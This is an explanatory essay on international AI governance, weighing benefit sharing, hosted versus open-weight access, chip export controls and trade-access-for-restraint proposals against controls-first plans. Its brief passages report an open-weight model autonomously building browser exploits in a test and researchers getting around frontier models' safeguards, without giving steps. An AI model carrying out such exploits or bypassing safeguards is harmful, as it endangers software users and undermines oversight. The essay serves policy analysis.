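# How AI access, benefit sharing and non-proliferation governance relate to one another

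## What is shared, what is controlled and who takes part

International AI governance is the set of agreements, national laws and company practices that apply to artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Much of it concerns three aims. Access is the ability to use an AI system, as distinct from owning, copying or modifying it. Benefit sharing covers efforts to bring AI's economic and social gains to people and countries that would otherwise get less of them. Non-proliferation is the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, from spreading to more states, groups or individuals. Policymakers can rarely handle these aims separately because all three concern the same models, and a model that helps a hospital's technicians find security holes can also help an intruder find them.

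### From chips to profits

AI models are developed on specialised chips. These cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), an introduction to the hardware by the research organisation Epoch AI. A few companies control bottlenecks in the supply chain. ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits, and Nvidia leads in advanced chip design. Developers install thousands of the chips in data centres, and the chips and data centres together are called compute.

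The developer then trains the model by running an enormous body of data through the chips while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) estimates that the compute cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It also cites a forecast that one training run might need $1 billion of compute by 2027. Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy for almost nothing. Using the model also requires chips. Businesses build products on it, customers pay, and some of the money becomes profit.

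A developer can let people use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software. The provider can watch those requests, refuse some, close an account or cut off a whole country. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and change the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that this allows private hosting and tailoring to particular tasks. But users can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the model. Open-weight models are not quite open source in the older sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by an advocate of open models,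 covered sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard open-source definition requires.

Sharing and control act at every link of this chain, though not always with equal force.

| Link | What its holders can share | What a control can limit there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Subsidised cloud computing, common pools of compute | Export of chips and chipmaking machines |
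| Data, skills and methods | Open datasets, training programmes, published methods | Leaks of secret training methods |
| The trained model | Open weights | Theft of the weights; publication of the weights |
| Use of the model | Cheaper or subsidised hosted access | Who may have an account, and for what purposes |
| Profits | Cash, shares, money for a global fund | Nothing directly, though money can buy chips |

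### Forms of benefit sharing and reasons for it

The left-hand side of that table follows Dennis and colleagues, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They sorted benefit-sharing proposals into three forms, which match stages of the chain: sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

In Kenya, which hosts no frontier developer (a maker of the most capable general-purpose models of the day), development resources might mean free cloud computing for start-ups in Nairobi, scholarships for engineers, or open datasets in Swahili. Microsoft and the technology company G42 have already set out to provide something similar, an innovation lab for local entrepreneurs in Nairobi, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for the country. Such resources let a country build its own systems for its languages, farms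 and clinics. They also depend heavily on one another, since chips are of little use without people who can use them, and datasets are of little use without chips. The same resources would also help someone build a harmful system, so Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could check what kind of work runs on the compute they share.

Sharing access to AI systems spares recipients the cost of developing their own. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, governments can subsidise subscriptions or finance exports, and developers can publish model weights. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Cheaper subscriptions would still not reach most people in some regions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

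Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something more urgent. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or pay into a global fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Money also doesn't make a country less dependent on foreign models unless the country spends it for that purpose.

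The right form of sharing depends on a programme's purpose, and Dennis and colleagues found three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is inclusive growth, meaning faster development in poorer countries and some protection for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading AI state may share to win allies and markets, to strengthen common defences against cyberattacks, or to make a rival less desperate to win a race. It may also offer conditional access, where a country receives benefits in return for commitments and loses them if it breaks those commitments. The usual model is the nuclear bargain, in which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

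These motives can conflict within a single programme. Suppose an American company gives Kenyan ministries cheap access to its models on condition that they use no other supplier's models. A Kenyan official who cares about growth may welcome the offer, while one who cares about self-determination will see it as creating a dependency. A strategist in Washington may favour the offer because of that dependency.

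### Controls, and whom they stop

Non-proliferation controls are rules and technical measures that slow or prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. There are four main kinds.

The United States uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries, with help from allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. Physical goods are easier to police than files, but some still get past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the gap as a sign of smuggling. It may well be, but customs figures cannot prove it.

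Security of model weights guards the finished file against hackers and disloyal staff. A thief who gets it skips the whole expense of training.

Limits on release determine what a developer offers to the public. A developer may withhold a model, open it to a few vetted users first, or host it without ever publishing the weights. Researchers use the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through an API while limiting how far they can alter its behaviour. Governments can also limit release. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

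Providers control the use of hosted models through accounts. They exclude some countries, check who their customers are, and watch for requests that look like preparation for a crime. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Syria or Venezuela, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in any of these countries or in Libya or Myanmar.

"Proliferation" covers two kinds of recipient that call for different measures. A state may want to train its own frontier models, and it has money, engineers and spies. A criminal gang or terrorist group usually wants to use someone else's model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat keeping a lead over other countries and keeping advanced capabilities from terrorists as separate tasks for a national AI project. One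 of their scenarios depends on this difference. In it, governments hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, which works only if security at those projects is strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

Chip controls, by contrast, can slow a government that needs many thousands of chips for training, but they barely affect a criminal who downloads a published model and rents a few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Epoch AI's test of what such a person could do. In an offline test environment and without human input, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analysed security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome. Spending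 of $1,000 is far too small for export licensing to catch.

### Using AI and having a say over it

A country can have access to the technology without having a say in its rules, and vice versa. Having a say means sharing in decisions such as which capabilities count as dangerous, which countries a supplier may cut off, and what a country must do to regain access.

In January 2025, people in Kenya could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, since none of the three companies excluded the country. But Kenya had no vote on the companies' lists of supported countries or their rules of use. Much of the world was in the same position. Dennis and colleagues warn that most nations may come to rely on foreign AI while having little influence over its development.

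If Kenya has access to the models and a vote in a body that sets the terms of supply, it has both access and a say. If it has the vote but its firms cannot obtain or afford the models, it has a say without access, and its delegates help to write safety rules for systems that hardly anyone at home can use. Kenyans had neither for nearly three weeks in June 2026 with respect to two of the strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic switched off for everyone after the US government ordered it to suspend use by foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026) covered the shutdown, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the end of the order.

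### Where things stood in late 2026

American companies make the leading models. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's general capability index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 the month before, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Computing capacity is similarly concentrated. About 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and roughly 18% to all other countries combined. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted three Chinese sites among the world's sixty largest.

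Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, and the best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be greater, because companies also have private models that outsiders cannot score.

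The gap looks somewhat wider for hacking skill. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and judged in December that it had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure with a different index. So a country that loses its hosted access can download a model nearly as good some months later, as can a criminal, provided they have the chips to run it.

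People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do, in four broad ways. Some would offer useful AI and other benefits to countries that agree to limits on dangerous development. Others would put controls first and share only what cannot weaken them. A third group sees wide distribution, including open weights, as a protection because it gives defenders good tools and keeps power from being concentrated among a few. A fourth group holds that every country is owed a fair share of the gains and a voice in the rules, whether or not it has anything to offer in return.

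They disagree on four questions, and evidence can at least narrow the disagreement. The first is whether a supplier can share useful AI and still withhold the dangerous capability when both come from the same weights. The second is whether states have held back from a technology before because others shared its benefits with them. The third is whether countries that had no part in making the rules comply with them or turn to another supplier. The fourth, a practical one, is whether any one institution could spread AI's benefits and police its dangers without neglecting one of the two jobs.

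## The case for trading access for restraint

Some researchers think that sharing and control depend on each other. They argue that a government will accept limits on dangerous AI development if the limits come with benefits it wants, and that a supplier can safely share generously only with governments that have accepted limits. Their usual model is the nuclear bargain, which goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953.

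### The Chips for Peace package

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applied the idea to AI. It proposed that the United States and its democratic allies found a group of states, open to most countries willing to follow its rules. Every member would make three commitments together.

The first commitment is safety regulation. Any frontier system that a company built or used on a member's territory would have to meet common standards for preventing global catastrophe. Governments would monitor the biggest users of cloud computing to find the developers of these systems. Models without dangerous capabilities would be exempt. The second commitment is benefit sharing. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. The third is non-proliferation. Members would work together on security rules for model weights, export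 controls and perhaps mechanisms inside chips to keep outsiders from building, stealing or buying high-risk systems.

O'Keefe meant regulation, benefit sharing and chip controls as one package because each part makes up for a weakness in another. Regulation requires a country to give something up, and the shared benefits compensate for that. Regulation also gives countries outside the agreement a reason to attract AI companies with looser laws, and the chip controls limit what those countries could offer.

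If Kenya joined, it would write the safety standards into its law and check who was renting large amounts of computing power in its data centres. In return, it could ask for subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to Swahili, chips reserved for running them, or cash. If it broke the rules, the other members could expel it and cut off its supply of frontier hardware and software. They could do this because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe compares the chips to highly enriched uranium in this respect, though he grants that chips have far more harmless uses.

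O'Keefe also recognized that a member might collect chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. Benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipients and still "robust to their defection", and he did not claim to know how to design them. He added that governments might be lenient with their national champions, and that the scheme would be much less effective if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out.

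### What each side would hand over

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) describes the trade in more detail from the American side. The US government could give allies monitored access to private frontier models, and in exchange the allies would take steps at home to stop the spread of weaponised AI. The supplier can adjust this access by offering a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old. It can also filter the answers, slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. The deal could also include money, help against terrorism and invitations to test new models.

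Justen would use a similar trade with rivals. The United States might give a competitor AI tools useful mainly for defence, and in exchange the competitor would stop certain high-risk projects and refrain from stealing model weights. This would make the American lead more secure and could give American developers time for safety work. But Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development, because the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return. A concession that large might require "power-sharing", meaning transfers that change the balance of power between the two sides, such as model weights or a veto over the release of new systems.

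People with different aims have proposed trading access for restraint. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution, technology transfer and non-proliferation in one scheme meant to serve countries that might otherwise miss AI's gains. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended offering other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their desire for frontier computing capacity of their own. It also backed data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the American lead in compute. Adan and colleagues start from fairness and CNAS from American advantage, so they would probably disagree about how much the recipients should get.

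The leading country must want the deal too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses game theory to model two rivals deciding whether to join an AI treaty. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race may still do better by joining if it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and doesn't value victory too highly. If the leader still refuses, the country behind can offer concessions, so the weaker side can end up rewarding the stronger one for restraint.

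### When a state joins and when it keeps its word

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, separates two decisions that the proposals often run together: whether a state joins and whether it then complies. Let A be the yearly value of access to the state, c the yearly cost of the restraint it promises, and t any side payment. The outside option, o, is what the state would get each year by staying out, for example from a rival supplier. The state joins if

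A − c + t ≥ o

Suppose a state gains 10 from access, loses 4 from restraint, and would get 7 by staying out. Membership yields 6, so the state stays out. A side payment of 2 raises that to 8, so it joins.

It may still cheat. Say that secretly breaking the rules brings a one-time gain of g, that the other members detect it with probability p, and that they then expel the cheat for good. Expulsion costs the state its yearly margin over the outside option, A − c + t − o, starting next year. The state cares somewhat less about next year than about this one, and less again about the year after, so let d be the weight it puts on each year relative to the year before. The weights on all future years add up to d / (1 − d). The state therefore keeps its word if

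p × d × (A − c + t − o) / (1 − d) ≥ g

With p at 0.5, d at 0.9 and g at 15, the state that joined for a side payment of 2 expects to lose only 4.5 by cheating, which is less than g, so it cheats. If its outside option were worth 1, it would expect to lose 31.5 and would comply.

| Case | Value of membership | Outside option | Margin | Expected loss from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
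| No side payment | 6 | 7 | −1 | none | Stays out |
| Side payment of 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4.5 | Joins and cheats |
| Side payment of 2, poor outside option | 8 | 1 | 7 | 31.5 | Joins and complies |
| Side payment of 2, access worth 20, good outside option | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4.5 | Joins and cheats |

In the last row, the state gets more than twice as much from membership as in the row above, yet it cheats because a rival could offer nearly as much. The margin over the outside option deters cheating, and a larger benefit helps only to the extent that it widens that margin. Better inspection can't make up for the small margin here, because with a margin of 1, even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 9.

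The illustration makes the bargain look stronger than it is because of two assumptions. It assumes that the supplier would expel a state that cheats, although the supplier would then lose a customer, possibly to a rival. It also assumes that the gain from cheating is fixed. A state that has received advanced chips under the agreement can do more with them in secret, so sharing chips may raise both A and g.

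In 2026, a state that turns down a deal for American AI has a serious alternative, because Chinese models are only months behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that states' incentives when they sign may depend sensitively on that gap. The American advantage is even smaller for everyday office work, if ORF Middle East is right that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business uses. It is probably largest for the newest hacking and cyber-defence skills. In June 2026 the European Union was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos to study it, and no European bank had the model, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). This makes it awkward to trade access for restraint, because suppliers have most reason to withhold the access that gives them the most leverage.

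### When conditions become coercion

A supplier can widen the gap between joining and staying out by making membership better or non-membership worse. Most of the proposals do some of both. Chips for Peace would deny chips to states that refuse its terms, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-participants' access to the most advanced chips.

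Critics see a risk of coercion here. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading AI state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease them in exchange for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. In a version of the illustration, a state has an outside option worth 7. The supplier's controls reduce it to 1, and the supplier then offers membership worth 6, with no side payment. The state joins and complies because 6 is better than 1, but it is worse off than it was before the controls, which an observer could not tell from its signature.

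One reply is to change who writes the terms. O'Keefe wanted the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide which benefits to share, and well represented from the start in shaping the whole package. He also wanted procedures to curb unilateral action by the more powerful members.

A second reply is to compare membership with what a state had before the controls, rather than with what it would have under them. By that standard, the supplier in the example owes a side payment of at least 1, which would bring the state back to 7. The standard works well for controls that a supplier invents as leverage, but less well for controls that respond to a real danger, because a country has no obvious claim to compensation for losing something that nobody should have sold it. Governments will disagree about which kind a given control is, and Dennis and colleagues point out that even well-meant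 safety rules can concentrate power in a few hands.

The supplier has its own reason to limit its demands, since each new one raises c and reduces the margin that keeps the other side complying. A member with nothing left to lose may stay in the agreement and cheat.

A supplier with the leverage to attach conditions to AI access can also choose their purpose, which may not be safety. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its June 2026 summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, and 35 economies signed its statement on AI. The statement commits signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). O'Keefe had hoped that the American coalition would ask its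 partners for safety rules. Pax Silica asked for something closer to the reverse, though Bean notes the criticism that it binds nobody.

### The dilemma of revocable access

Hosted access suits the bargain because the supplier can withdraw it. If Kenya broke its commitments, the supplier could close Kenyan accounts immediately, and the prospect of that loss enforces the agreement. But the supplier could also close them if Kenya kept its commitments. Once Kenya's hospitals and tax offices depend on the model, the supplier can threaten to cut off access for purposes unrelated to the agreement. For this reason, Justen argues that revocable benefits require more credibility from the supplier than benefits it can't take back. Dennis and colleagues add that if promised benefits stop, a country that has planned around them may end up more vulnerable than it was before.

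Handing over the model's weights reverses both problems. Nobody has to trust the supplier after delivery, and the recipient can keep its hospitals running whatever happens in Washington. But the supplier loses its leverage. In the illustration, an expelled state that kept the weights would still get a benefit of 10 from the model. It would recover the 4 it had given up through restraint and lose only the side payment of 2, so it would be better off leaving from the first day.

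The events of June 2026 suggest how far foreign governments should trust a supplier that can switch off their access. That month, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including use by the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Customers abroad therefore lost access because of a security worry inside the United States, though they had broken no agreement.

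Cut-offs of that kind also weaken the incentive to comply, because a state that expects to lose access whatever it does has less to lose by cheating. In the illustration, one state complied because its expected loss was 31.5. If there were also a one-in-ten chance each year that the supplier would permanently end its access for unrelated reasons, the effective weight on next year would drop from 0.9 to 0.81, the expected loss would fall to 14.9, and the state would narrowly prefer to cheat. An 18-day interruption is much milder than permanent loss, but governments use such events to estimate the chance of something worse.

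Other American decisions have shifted in much the same way. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into three groups for the export of advanced chips and the storage of model weights, with almost no restrictions on close allies. A week before the rule was to take effect in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it. According to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration asked American developers in 2026 not to give unreleased models to the AI Security Institute in Britain, one of America's closest allies, then reversed itself in October.

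A company's promise offers little protection against this. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had still not published its framework for such decisions in October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

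Supporters of the bargain have several answers. Justen suggests that both sides begin with small, reversible steps. China, for example, might pause a project without dismantling it, so that it could resume work if the United States broke its word. Both could also put money in escrow with a neutral party, and a side that defected would lose its deposit. A treaty ratified by Congress would be harder to abandon than a letter from an official. Rasser proposes that Congress set up an agency to review the security of frontier models, with remedies short of a worldwide shutdown and eventually mutual recognition with allies. At the G7 summit in June, according to Reuters, leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the American ban. An exemption would have helped the countries on the list, but perhaps not for long, since the country that grants one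 can usually withdraw it.

Recipients can also protect themselves. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but no frontier developer, to combine weaker models of their own with import deals from several suppliers. This makes them harder to blackmail, but it also partly weakens a supplier's enforcement, because they lose less if the supplier cuts off access when they break their commitments.

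There may be room for a compromise between them. Suppose the supplier hosts its newest model and also hands over the weights of an older one, so that an expelled state would have 4 a year to fall back on instead of 1. The state's margin shrinks from 7 to 4, and its expected loss from 31.5 to 18, still more than the 15 it could gain by cheating. A fallback worth 5 would be too good, because the expected loss would drop to 13.5, less than the gain from cheating. Nobody knows the real values well enough to set the limit this precisely. But the example suggests that a recipient can have some security without the agreement failing, as long as the newest models stay clearly better than the ones it owns.

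These devices might all fail if one country gains a very large lead in AI. Justen warns that a country with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other governments might refuse agreements that would otherwise suit them if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the United States was about to reach that position. This problem, which Justen leaves unsolved, gives governments that want such a bargain a reason to start early, while the leader would still face consequences for breaking a promise.

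### Countries with little to trade

Kenya has no frontier AI programme to give up, so it would lose almost nothing by agreeing to restraint and would happily do so for a modest benefit. But a supplier that cared only about stopping rival programmes would have little reason to offer even that. This creates a bad incentive, and Justen worries that if the United States rewards countries for slowing their AI development, some will speed it up first in order to have something to give up.

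The reply is that suppliers want more than restraint on frontier programmes. They also want customs officers who stop smuggled chips, cloud companies that know who their customers are, and police who go after people using AI to attack hospitals abroad. Many countries can provide these without training a large model, and a few, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, also control bottlenecks in the chip industry. When European leaders asked the United States to share its newest models in June 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, pointed to the two economies' interconnected financial systems and spoke of "complementary strengths", according to The National (2026). Granting access in return for duties that any member can perform would also remove the reward for starting a programme just to cancel it.

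This reply partly works, but countries would receive benefits according to their usefulness to the supplier. A government that controls a busy electronics port could ask for a lot, while a poor, landlocked country with few data centres could ask for very little, even though its people may need the technology more. O'Keefe personally regards using AI's gains to lift the whole world economy as a moral imperative, and Chips for Peace directs its benefits towards the Global South partly for that reason. Trading access for restraint doesn't justify that aim, so for the countries with least to trade, the case for sharing has to rest on need, fairness or the suppliers' interest in winning friends.

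## The case for putting controls first

Trading access for restraint assumes that a supplier can share something valuable without making the world more dangerous. Some researchers doubt this is true of the most capable models. They would first stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, then share only what recipients can't use to cause mass harm. Most of them don't oppose sharing itself, but they want controls in place first because a government can grant a withheld benefit later, while nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

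### Why every extra holder matters

The argument starts from the risk that a few people could cause a catastrophe. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a similar group with AI help could make an engineered pathogen, which, unlike sarin, would spread by itself. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) begins with researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina who, without meaning any harm, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

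Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would withhold it if attackers gain more and the damage could be catastrophic. They put engineered pathogens in this second group because a cure takes longer to develop than an attack. They also include attacks on power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave software unpatched for years because they can't shut it down. They consider frequently updated software such as Chrome more resilient, which fits Epoch AI's test, in which an open-weight model broke into Firefox but not Chrome. So the case for control is stronger for biology and old infrastructure than for hacking in general.

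The risk also grows with the number of holders. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of seriously misusing it or losing it to someone who does. If these risks are independent, the chance that this happens with at least one of n holders in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of a failure in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
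| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

For 100 holders to pose the same total risk as five, each would have to be about twenty times safer, with a yearly risk of 0.05%.

The 1% is invented, and assuming that holders fail independently is a strong assumption. Holders who run the same model behind the same safeguards share its flaws, so a single new trick could defeat all of them in the same week. If all 100 always failed together or not at all, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be 1% instead of 63%. But the average number of failures would still be one a year, because all 100 would fail at once about once a century on average.

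One failure can also cause others. If one of five holders lets the model's weights leak onto the internet, the number of holders grows and nobody can count them.

Holders also differ in how risky they are. Suppose 99 careful holders each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and one reckless holder has a risk of 20%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 28% a year, and excluding the reckless holder cuts it to about 9%. Choosing holders well can therefore matter more than keeping them few. The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure would do. If one of 100 holders misuses the model, the other 99 may be able to resist with the same tools, but if there is only one holder, nobody else has those tools.

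A developer can't correct a mistaken release of a model's weights. Testers may find the model harmless when the developer publishes them, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can keep improving it, for instance by training it on virology papers, until it has capabilities the tests didn't show.

Sharing AI with rival states can also speed up a race. Barnett and Scher consider it dangerous to spread a model that is good at AI research, even if it is useless as a weapon, because more projects could then work at the frontier and a coordinated pause would be harder to arrange. Even joint safety work can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that training models on people's ratings of their answers improves their performance as well as their safety.

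Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals may still be able to safely share research on verifying AI agreements and on shared protocols. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war.

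### Different rules for rivals and terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known plan of this kind. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring rival states through the threat of sabotage. A government that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence could expect them to disable its project, first by covert tampering, then by open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so it proposes keeping dangerous capabilities out of their reach. Even hostile governments might cooperate on that, since none of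 them wants terrorists to have such capabilities.

The controls would begin with chips. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track resales and send inspectors to check that the chips were where the owners claimed. The chips could also confirm their own location and stop working if smugglers took them abroad. Developers would secure model weights against a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee, though not against a superpower. Hendrycks and colleagues think that securing weights against a superpower could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Providers of hosted models would check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate project could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

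This would still allow a lot of sharing. A Kenyan clinic could use a hosted model, and a Kenyan virologist could apply for the restricted functions. But Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement that would bar developers everywhere from publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. They leave a larger division of the gains until last, after AI has made countries richer and relations have improved. Governments could then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing".

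*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the deterrence part of the plan. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and carrying out that threat could lead to nuclear war.

Barnett and Scher also think it reckless to rely on sabotage. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. One of their research questions is how far AI capabilities could spread before a halt became impossible. If there is such a point, a treaty on controls would have to be signed before capabilities spread that far.

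### A club, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare three ways governments could jointly control advanced AI. In the arithmetic above, a club keeps the number of holders small, a monopoly reduces it to one, and verified limits make each holder's AI less dangerous.

| Arrangement | Who holds the technology | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | A small club of major powers | Export controls, rules within the club, compensation for outsiders | Members may keep racing one another |
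| Verified limits | Any state, up to an agreed ceiling | Intrusive inspection, even of major powers | Major powers have never accepted anything similar |
| International monopoly | One international body | Control of an essential input, such as chips | One state could capture the body, or the body could seize power |

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the club the most feasible option. It has a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tracking goods that move between countries is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country. The major powers would also have less to fear from cheating, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

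A review of arms control treaties back to 1868 found no clear case of major powers agreeing to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not qualify, because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons, it provided for no verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. There is even less precedent for an international monopoly. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international body to control nuclear technology from the uranium mine onwards, but governments never created it.

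A club can work only if outsiders can enjoy the benefits of AI without holding the technology or its riskiest inputs. If the chips that run a national economy can also train dangerous models, few governments will accept being refused them. Club members must also lose interest in racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because another warhead added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. With AI, every advance may bring more power. If so, members will keep taking risks, and a small club won't make the world safe.

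Emery-Xu and colleagues add that partial exclusion can do more harm than good, because a state with fewer chips may skip safety work to keep up. This is a serious problem for putting controls first, since most controls are partial in practice. They conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement would suit AI best.

### Rationing chips by country

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most comprehensive attempt so far to ration computing power worldwide. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, and that the rule added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

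This rule sorted countries into three groups. The most favoured group had 18 members, including Britain, Germany and Japan. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically no advanced chips. Most of the world, including Kenya, fell in between, with a ceiling of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A government could double its ceiling by signing an agreement that brought its export controls and technology security into line with Washington's. Companies could earn much larger allowances by meeting American security standards, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the ceiling.

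This followed the controls-first logic, since a country or company could get more once it had shown it would protect what it already had. But the rule was aimed at states and did not restrict published weights.

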